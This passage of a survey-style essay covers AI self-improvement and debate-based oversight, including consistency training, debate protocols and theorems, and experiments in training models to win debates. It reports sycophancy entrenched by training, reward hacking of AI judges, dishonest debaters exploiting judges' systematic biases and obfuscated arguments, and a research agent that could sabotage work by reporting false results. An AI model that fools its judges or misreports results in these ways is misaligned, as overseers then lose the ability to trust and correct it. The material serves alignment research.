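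The order of the replies' probabilities can change if the model judges the replies separately and uses its scores as the reward. Suppose the same model is asked to mark the three replies and gives the partial answer 1 point, the full answer 2 and the change of subject 0. With τ = 1, the formula for π\* gives the full answer a probability of 59% after one round and the partial answer 36%. The model's behaviour has moved towards its stated judgement, which helps if that judgement is better than its habit.

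### What "success" means in the convergence theorems

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers guarantees for the repeated version of this process, with log-probability as the reward. Its central quantity is the *policy condition number*,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where y<sub>t</sub>\*(x) is the response that the model of round *t* finds most likely. This is the coverage coefficient, recalculated for each new model. In the table above it falls from 2 to about 1.02.

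The first theorem concerns a single round with *n* samples. Training fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite response a probability of one half or less, the range in which picking the likeliest word at each step can miss it. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which training fails is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose among. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 10,000 responses has a κ<sub>0</sub> of about 10,000, so one round with 10,000 samples can't reliably give it a clear favourite.

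The second theorem covers *T* rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here *c* is the lowest probability that the model gives its most likely response on any prompt in any round, and γ measures the smallest lead of that response over the second most likely. The second term depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With *n* = 10,000 and *c* = 0.01, each extra round divides it by about 3.3. The paper concludes that repeated self-reward overcomes a poor starting model.

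The definition of *c* makes this conclusion weaker than it sounds. Because *c* covers every round, including the start, κ<sub>0</sub> can't be larger than 1/*c*. The fading term is therefore never larger than the permanent one, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A hesitant starting model still affects the result through *c*.

For values, the definition of success matters more. In both theorems, the model succeeds by being confident in the response it favours, whichever that is. The run in the table counts as a success even if everyone would have preferred the full answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* acknowledges that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but its later rounds use the same reward and have no access to such a preference either. The theorems help explain why this training can settle down instead of collapsing, but they would also hold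 for a model with terrible values.

### How much better are models at checking?

Whether sharpening improves a model depends on how well its self-reward tracks quality, and that is measurable wherever the right answers are known. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers the model keeps after checking}) - J(\text{all its answers})$$

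where *J* is average quality by an outside standard. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 70% of those it keeps, the gap is 10 points. The *relative* gap is 25%, because checking has removed a quarter of the shortfall.

Models from several families wrote 128 answers to each question and checked every one. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from almost any method of checking, even though they got some answers right. For larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining computation when the checking method was suitable.

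Two other tasks gave more extreme results. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models answered up to 41% correctly, but the gap stayed below one point at every size, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is far easier than finding one, the model with 72 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by discarding answers it judged wrong. Versions with seven billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a given model to check. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger ones may well be able to check more.

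Repeating the process soon stopped helping. In training on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the apparent gain in the first round came from the smaller models learning the required answer format. The models also lost variety. After training, a single attempt was more likely to be right, but a large set of attempts was less likely to include a right answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. In value learning, a good but unusual reply could disappear in the same way.

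Nobody can calculate this gap for advice to the grieving sister without a standard for *J*, and a model's high marks for its own replies don't supply one. In these experiments, every model's most common mark was 10 out of 10.

### Feedback that cannot correct itself

The gap closed because nothing new entered the loop. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks how much a system could improve under that restriction. An agent learns inside a closed system while an outside observer assesses its performance. The agent never receives those assessments, so it has to learn from an internal substitute, such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul calls the process *Socratic learning* when the agent's outputs become its later inputs and both are in language.

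A closed system can succeed on three conditions. Its internal feedback must be informative and stay aligned with the observer's standard. It must keep generating experience that covers everything the observer cares about, and it needs enough memory and computation. Schaul argues that if all three hold, only resources would limit improvement. One example is a system searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem when Schaul wrote. The system proposes lemmas, proves what it can and builds on the results, while a proof-checking program supplies feedback that remains correct however far the search goes.

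Values have no proof checker, and Schaul found that no existing method of training language models gave adequate feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word is tied to real text but only loosely to what users need. Human preferences are the right kind of feedback, but a system that collects them is no longer closed. Using a reward model trained on old preferences closes the system again but brings back reward hacking. Reinforcement learning corrects behaviour that earns poor feedback but has no way to correct the feedback itself.

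Schaul proposes replacing the single critic with many narrow language games, each with a scoring rule that is reliable for that game. A "meta-critic" would decide which games to keep, perhaps after seeing what the agent learned from them. Judging a whole game by its results may be easier than judging every reply. But in a closed system the meta-critic has no access to the observer's standard either, so it can keep a game that teaches the wrong thing.

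Schaul also asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers, beginning with Socrates and his disciples, who deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years. They could discover that two of their principles conflict, or that a principle has consequences none of them can accept. But if people outside the circle came to resent being spared bad news, the philosophers could not learn this by arguing among themselves.

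### Contradictions as a source of correction

Finding conflicts among one's own principles is still worth something. If a model gives opposite answers to two questions that deserve the same one, at least one answer is wrong, and no outside judge is needed to see that. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for *self-consistency* directly. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They would add a function φ that scores responses to related prompts together, for example 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they conflict, and train the model to raise

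$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p(\cdot|x_1),\;y_2\sim p(\cdot|x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]$$

Pres and colleagues' main example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each sycophantic answer may look reasonable alone, but the fault shows when two users ask the same question, reveal different opinions, and get different answers. They argue that noticing an inconsistency is much easier than writing a consistent answer from scratch, so a language model can do the checking.

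A model can satisfy φ with useless replies, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore propose to combine the new consistency objective with ordinary training for helpfulness, or to limit how far training can move the model.

Someone also has to decide which prompts should get the same answer. This is easy in arithmetic, because a user's opinion has no bearing on the sum. But if one grieving sister says she wants the whole truth and another says she can't bear any more, that may be a good reason to answer them differently. A φ that penalised the different answers would make the model worse. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) proves that steadily increasing consistency leads to steady improvement, but only for consistency across changes to the input that preserve the task. For values, a large part of the problem is knowing which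 changes preserve the task.

A contradiction doesn't show which side is wrong. Pres and colleagues include cases where a model's description of itself conflicts with its behaviour. A model that calls itself honest but often flatters users can become consistent by giving up flattery or by describing itself as a flatterer. Pres and colleagues treat both changes as useful, the first for improving a model and the second for understanding it, but only the first changes how the model treats people.

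#### Fitting many judgements together

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, have a more specific rule for choosing sides. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability a model gives to all of them together. To increase it, an algorithm repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again while showing it its current answers to the others. They connect this to *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the result of revising general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

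Unlike squaring, this process can overturn a model's first choice. In their example, a model has learned that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% use none and are split among four combinations of other sauces, at 17.5% each. Asked only about burgers, the model favours mustard, at 35%. Asked about both, it rates mayonnaise on both as the most coherent answer, even though only a minority of people eat that way. A coherent moral outlook that few people hold could prevail over more common views in the same way, because those views are split among more combinations.

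In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics questions in sets of 100, without an answer key. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but picking that round would require an answer key. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but poor, so Qiu and colleagues drew half of the new answers from the original context.

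In another of their tests, judgement failed and coherence did better. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems, and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones. But the honest solutions made one another easier to predict than the deceptive ones did, and a score based on this separated the two groups better than probability did.

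Qiu and colleagues write that the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", and they don't claim that coherence produces truth without it. Their theorem gives the best worst-case guarantee when the model's prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers, but they caution that this doesn't make the method best in typical cases. The mathematics texts a model is pretrained on mostly contain valid steps, but the texts about how to treat people include prejudice and cruelty as well as kindness, and prejudiced or cruel views can be coherent too.

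#### Consistent faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model starts with a fault. They trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven methods that reward various kinds of agreement with the model's own outputs:

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer |
|---|---|
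| Emergent misalignment (broad misconduct learned from narrow bad examples) | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on accidental patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to simple arithmetic problems. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward-hacking answers varied widely. Two of the methods train a model to answer a leading question as it would answer a neutral one. This works if the neutral answer is sound, but the models were often sycophantic on neutral questions too, so the training spread the sycophancy.

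In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on one of their own answers per prompt, without scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking about as often as the consistency methods did but left sycophancy almost unchanged, so choosing or revising answers seems to have caused the increase in sycophancy. Choosing answers with an outside reward model also made sycophancy worse, so using an outside judge does not prevent the problem if that judge shares the model's fault.

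These faults were artificial, and ordinary post-training made a large difference. Sycophancy rose by about 20 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed on average in versions already trained to follow instructions. Those versions may have already learned a better habit from human feedback, which the loop then reinforced.

### When can recognition outrun conduct?

A small calculation shows how good the model's judgement has to be. Suppose that a full answer really is better for bereaved people who ask a direct question, and that the model gives one with probability *s*. Each round it writes two replies, picks the one it prefers, and learns to imitate its choices. If it picks the full answer with probability *p* whenever the two replies differ, the new share is

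$$s' = s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,p$$

This is greater than *s* exactly when *p* is above one half. Starting from 20%, a model with *p* = 0.8 gives the full answer 71% of the time after four rounds, while a model with *p* = 0.2 does so less than 1% of the time. Each model moves steadily towards the replies it prefers.

There are good reasons to expect *p* to be above one half for some kinds of conduct. A model writes its reply one word at a time, and an opening such as "There was nothing you could have done" can commit it to a falsehood that is obvious on rereading. In a long conversation it may break a promise or contradict its earlier advice. A model that is able to check its work can find these faults from the text alone, as it could find errors in a Sudoku. The first stage of Constitutional AI relied on this ability when it had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies.

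Reflection can also extend a principle to new cases. A model may accept that adults have a right to their own medical information and still give evasive answers to elderly patients. Comparing the principle with those answers could lead it to see that age alone doesn't justify the difference. It would then have worked out a consequence of a principle it already accepted, without learning any new fact about the world. If the principle is sound, its conduct would have improved by a standard other than the model's own habits.

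A model may fail to recognise a bad reply because the mistake that produced the reply also shapes its verdict. A model that has learned from thousands of approving users to treat comfort as kindness will probably write comforting replies and also rate them highly. Asking it to think longer may only produce better arguments for comfort. Comparing its verdicts across cases won't help if it makes the same mistake in all of them. If it has a sound principle alongside many unsound habits, making them consistent may mean giving up the principle.

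Sometimes the model lacks a fact rather than being biased, as with the trivia questions. It can't learn from writing or rereading a reply whether this woman wants to hear that her brother might have lived. A friend who is unsure can ask her how much she wants to know.

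## Why might debate favour true answers?

A model that writes answers and also judges them has no way to catch a mistake it makes in both roles. Debate leaves the verdict to a judge outside the model and uses self-play to inform that judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions too complicated for a person to judge unaided. The game has five steps:

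1. Two models, normally copies of one network, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to reward whichever model said the most useful true thing.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to win more often.

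After training, users need only the answer from step 2.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both models will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, and that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium. They treat the claim as empirical, so it may hold only for some questions and judges.

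Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one model can't find another statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. By then the dispute has narrowed to a small question the judge can look up, in this case how long a passport takes to arrive.

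Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday, and one proposes Alaska while the other answers with Bali. A complete case for either destination would be a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both models play well, that branch is evidence about the whole tree, because a model with a better reply would have used it. A model that switches from Bali to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has already conceded that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

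### What a limited judge could decide

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replace the person with a program *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Working alone, *H* can decide the problems in a class called P. If a model proposes a solution and *H* only has to check it, the class is NP. Adding an opponent who may reply once gives questions of the form

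$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, Alice has a statement *x* that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* Bob makes. If the number of alternating statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most researchers believe it extends far beyond NP.

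Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total, so at least one count is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice divides that half in two, and so on. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

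The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge program never fails. Bob, for example, must know in every round which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy, and its main lesson is that a weak judge doesn't by itself limit debate to easy questions.

### Recognising a digit from six pixels

Their one experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that they had trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the researchers assigned one to defend the right digit and the other a wrong one. The debaters took turns revealing pixels that contained ink, four or six in total. A search program chose their moves by simulating 10,000 continuations, with full access to the judge. The table gives the percentage of images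 on which the judge reached the right answer:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Commitment made a large difference, because a liar who can adapt its story to the pixels already shown has many more ways to win. The test was generous to the liar even in the last column, because the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

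When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were fairly scattered, but in debate they clustered on 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. But the rules helped the honest debater in one respect, because neither debater could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters who use words can lie about nearly everything until the judge checks something.

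### A verdict in place of a rule

Irving and colleagues point out that AlphaZero already fits this model, with the rules of Go as the judge. A novice can't tell whether a move AlphaZero recommends is good, but can watch two copies play on from that move and count the score. Debate keeps the contest but replaces the final score with a person's verdict, which, unlike the score, isn't correct by definition. Its reliability depends on each model exposing the other's errors until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the person to judge correctly.

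Unlike a self-rewarding model, the debaters receive outside information at the end of every game, in the form of the judge's verdict. The judge also benefits from the debaters' knowledge and computation, as when Bob mentions the express passport service. But if both debaters are copies of one network, an error that neither notices never comes up, much as large rings seldom came up in KataGo's games. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, but that model, like any other reward model, could be open to reward hacking.

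Self-play could also cycle between strategies. Irving and colleagues describe a case where both models learn to be honest and lose the habit of refuting lies because they no longer encounter any. If one model then starts lying again, it wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees stable training.

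### How long must a debate be?

A short debate can reach the wrong answer even when the judge is careful and the evidence is truthful. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified game called *feature debate*. The answer to a question depends on certain features of the world, and two debaters each reveal *N* features, which they can't lie about. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each feature, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. The closer a debater's answer is to the judge's final estimate, compared with the opponent's answer, the higher its score.

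If the question depends on at most *N* features, the true answer wins, because an honest debater can reveal all of them without the opponent's help. If it depends on even one more, the worst-case error can be as large as possible. Kovařík and Carey constructed three kinds of question on which debate does badly.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a claim is true only if four facts all hold, each fact has an even chance of holding, and each debater may reveal two. All four do hold. The honest debater reveals two of them, the dishonest one reveals something irrelevant, and the judge correctly works out that the claim has a 25% chance of being true.

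Other debates never converge on an answer. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of facts hold, each new fact can reverse it. A judge who expects no more surprises becomes nearly certain of one side, then of the other, and the last speaker wins. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an apparent problem that takes the honest debater several turns to explain away.

Reversing the speaking order can help detect some of these failures. In feature debate, if speaking last is worth up to δ to a debater who plays perfectly, the possible error is at least δ/2. But a debate can still be wrong when reversing the order changes nothing. Order doesn't matter when pieces of evidence are independent, because each adds a fixed amount to the *log-odds* of a claim, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it is true to the chance that it is false.

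A debate that is too short can mislead the judge, because two strong reasons can outweigh many modest ones if the judge doesn't hear them all. Suppose the log-odds that a claim is true start at 0, four facts add 2 each and two facts subtract 3 each. The total is +2, or an 88% chance that the claim is true. If each debater can present only two facts, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 − 3 = −2, and the judge puts the chance at 12%. If each has four turns, the opponent runs out of evidence after two, and the judge hears all six facts and arrives at 88%.

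### Flaws that neither side can find

Feature debate assumes that both debaters know everything relevant. Real models have limited computing power, which causes problems in *recursive* debate. In this form of debate, one model splits its claim into smaller claims, the other chooses one to challenge, and the process repeats until the judge can check what remains.

Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of them wrong, and either model would need a year to check any step. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is false, but he has to identify the wrong step, and a guess has only a 1 in 100 chance of being right. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. This is an *obfuscated argument*, and it makes a false claim harder to refute than to defend. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such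 arguments emerged without prompting in experiments Barnes described in 2020. The judge can't simply reject all such arguments, because a correct argument with 100 hard steps looks the same.

#### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by giving up recursion. A model must write out its full reasoning in steps that a person could check. The opponent then points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. With a legal contract, for example, the judge would read a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

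Under suitable assumptions, a form of debate can provably verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Competition between the two sides is essential, because the long-established methods for checking a single powerful but untrusted program with a weak verifier need the task as explicit code, and nobody can write human judgement that way.

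The drawback is that the model has to write out its reasoning. A model defending a large computer program would have to document how and why every part works, which recursive debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The method also can't help when a model reaches a conclusion in a way it can't break into steps that people can judge.

#### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper, is still recursive, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

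In the example with 100 steps, Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice doesn't know which step is wrong, so she can't point to an estimate that is clearly wrong. Yet Bob's estimates are compatible with exactly one step being wrong every time, which would mean the conclusion always fails. An argument therefore no longer wins by default when neither side can find a flaw in it.

Under the same estimates, a correct argument that needs all 100 steps would fail. An honest Alice must instead find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. To argue that a computer program works, she might offer enough tests that her conclusion remains probable even if Bob doubts each test a little. If she can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the method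 less useful without causing false claims to be accepted.

They prove that Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the paper's present authors found and corrected. The guarantee has two weaknesses. It holds only on average over many questions, so some false answers can get through, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, which makes it harder to learn.

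*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Bob can either challenge a subclaim or win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If fewer than half of the 99 are actually sound and support the assumption, at least 17 of those 66 must be false examples, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one at random. If she claims only 50 of the 99, a single false example could overturn the conclusion, so Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

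The chances multiply when the debate has several levels. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, a single attempt exposes a lie one time in 64, and about 190 attempts give a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking every subclaim, with 99 at each split, would mean looking at 970,299. Li and colleagues proved that, for every individual question, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress would need some assumption about how people judge.

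### How much does the judge have to read?

Bob needs many attempts in that example because he has to search for the lie. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge has very little work to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured this work in *Debate is efficient with your time* as the number of bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that the judge must read to decide correctly.

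The main technique is *cross-examination*. Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this means reading log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The judge can't read far fewer, because any question whose answer depends on all *n* of its inputs requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits.

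For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. The full transcript can still be enormous, and somebody has to produce it. The number of bits also doesn't directly measure human effort. Checking one logical step takes a moment, but deciding whether a contract clause is fair could take a lawyer an afternoon, even though the answer is a single yes or no.

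### When the judge is wrong

These theorems treat the judge's answers as the standard of truth, so at best debate leads to the conclusion that a person would reach after carefully checking the entire argument. If that person is biased, careful checking may not help. Doubly-efficient debate allows for random inconsistency in human judgement, but a dishonest debater can try to exploit a *systematic* error, one that the judge makes every time.

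The clustered errors in the MNIST experiment suggest how this could happen. Suppose a judge errs on only 1% of simple statements, and a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards any of 500 of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that the judge gets at least one of the 500 wrong. An honest opponent can block some of these attempts, but the judge's average accuracy is no longer a good predictor of who will win.

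Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) showed that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and argued that a judge must be reliable on the worst claims an adversary can reach. Irving and colleagues had already worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

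Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a possible remedy. If each of 11 judges errs 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong about 8% of the time. If all 11 err on the same cases because they share a misconception, the jury is no more accurate than one judge. A jury therefore helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and copies of one model may make nearly the same ones. It is unclear whether jurors should discuss the case, since discussion can spread errors as well as correct them.

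The UK AI Security Institute has asked whether weighting human judgements by confidence would improve training. This would help if confident judges were right more often, but a persuasive lie can also make people confident. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, human juries were most accurate when judgements were weighted this way, while using larger panels of language models did not reliably improve accuracy.

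### What would debate have to prove about a model?

A *safety case* is an argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an argument would need if developers had trained a model through debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the research by reporting false results. One copy of the agent advises developers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline datacentre, which the developers reset after each job.

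The argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the model close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share from growing.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first part fails if a model avoids trying certain winning arguments during training, because training then never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues had some ideas for ruling this out but no dependable method. The second part needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and for this they relied on prover-estimator debate, which requires stable arguments. The second part also needs human judges who reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them, so a systematic error in the judges would undermine the whole case.

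The last part limits where developers could use the argument. An error rate of 1% over 10,000 answers allows 100 wrong ones, and the guarantee doesn't prevent those from being the most damaging 100. This is tolerable only in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage before further training corrects the model. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind, but they expected better methods to strengthen it.

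They also restricted the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding any that involve value judgements. They considered the setting low-stakes partly because they expected people to have less systematic bias about these research questions. A completed case could therefore give developers grounds to trust the agent's report that an experiment had worked, but it would not cover answers that depend on value judgements, such as advice to a grieving sister.

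## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The theory of debate assumes skilled debaters and a judge who gets simple claims right. Real models argue imperfectly and judges can fall for bad arguments, so researchers have tested debate on questions with known answers. The first tests with language models did not train the models to win debates. They measured only whether reading a debate helped a judge pick the right answer more often.

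Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer that is sometimes wrong. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) write in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that debate beat consultancy in these tests, and that its lead grew with the debaters' ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found much the same for reading comprehension but not for other kinds of task. Carro and colleagues point out that debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge can see everything that the debaters see. Part of the early success therefore came from debaters passing on evidence that the judge lacked.

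### The first gains from self-play

Arnesen and colleagues also hid the stories from the judge, and they trained the debaters by self-play. Two copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model defended opposing answers to a question. Each wrote an opening speech, read the other's, and then wrote a second. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the speeches and gave its confidence in each answer.

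Whenever the copy being trained had to speak, it wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence at the ends of the branches that followed it. A variant of DPO then trained the model towards the higher-scoring speeches, without using the answer key. The judge was four percentage points more accurate on debates between copies of the trained model than on debates between copies of the untrained one. Training consultants to persuade a judge did not clearly improve accuracy.

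The debaters also developed better habits. After training, they quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants tended to quote less. In a trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations had already appeared in its first. Debaters who won more often with the trained judge also won more often with a different, untrained one. This link was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on the trained judge in particular.

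Refutation was supposed to be the reason debate works, but it contributed little here. Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge read:

| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side only | 68% |
| Each side separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both sides together, neither having read the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Verdicts were equally accurate when each side gave only one speech and could not reply. The judge benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers.

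The researchers assigned the answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate improves the answers a model gives when none are assigned. Developers care more about this than about the judge's accuracy, because users will get an answer without a debate.

### One model as generator and critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class in two roles. As the *generator*, it wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and as the *critic*, it wrote a short critique of that solution. The judge, a smaller model (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) whose weights stayed fixed, read both texts and voted on whether the generator's final answer was correct.

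The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The generator's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share, so if the generator won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Each role made up roughly half of each training batch. In both roles, the policy could reason before responding, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

The team ran two comparisons. Ordinary RLAIF kept the judge but dropped the critic. RLVR replaced the judge with a program that checked the final answer against the correct one. The other runs used the correct answers only for measurement. Working alone, the judge model solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

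| Training | What decides the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Program checks the answer | 77.3% |

RLVR beat RLAIF by 4.7 points, and debate recovered 2.1 of them, or 45%. The 45% is less precise than it looks because the team ran RLVR only once, RLAIF three times and debate four times. They also acknowledge that counting several attempts at the same problem as independent makes their statistics overconfident.

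The two methods differed more after accuracy peaked. RLAIF's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas debate took longer to reach its best accuracy but stayed close to it. The table shows the best point of each run, which can't be identified without an answer key. Developers without one must guess when to stop training, and they lose much less accuracy by stopping late if they use debate.

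### Measuring the judge's decline

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here *a* is the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and *b* the number that it rejects. For wrong answers, *c* is the number it accepts and *d* the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

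Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of these along with 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.40. Later the generator becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate, and the judge accepts 74 of the correct answers and 23 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.85 to 0.97. The judge is still right 76% of the time, down slightly from 80%, but the coefficient drops to 0.17 because the judge now accepts nearly everything.

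This is roughly what happened with RLAIF, where the coefficient fell steadily as the reward rose. With debate it stayed stable for much longer.

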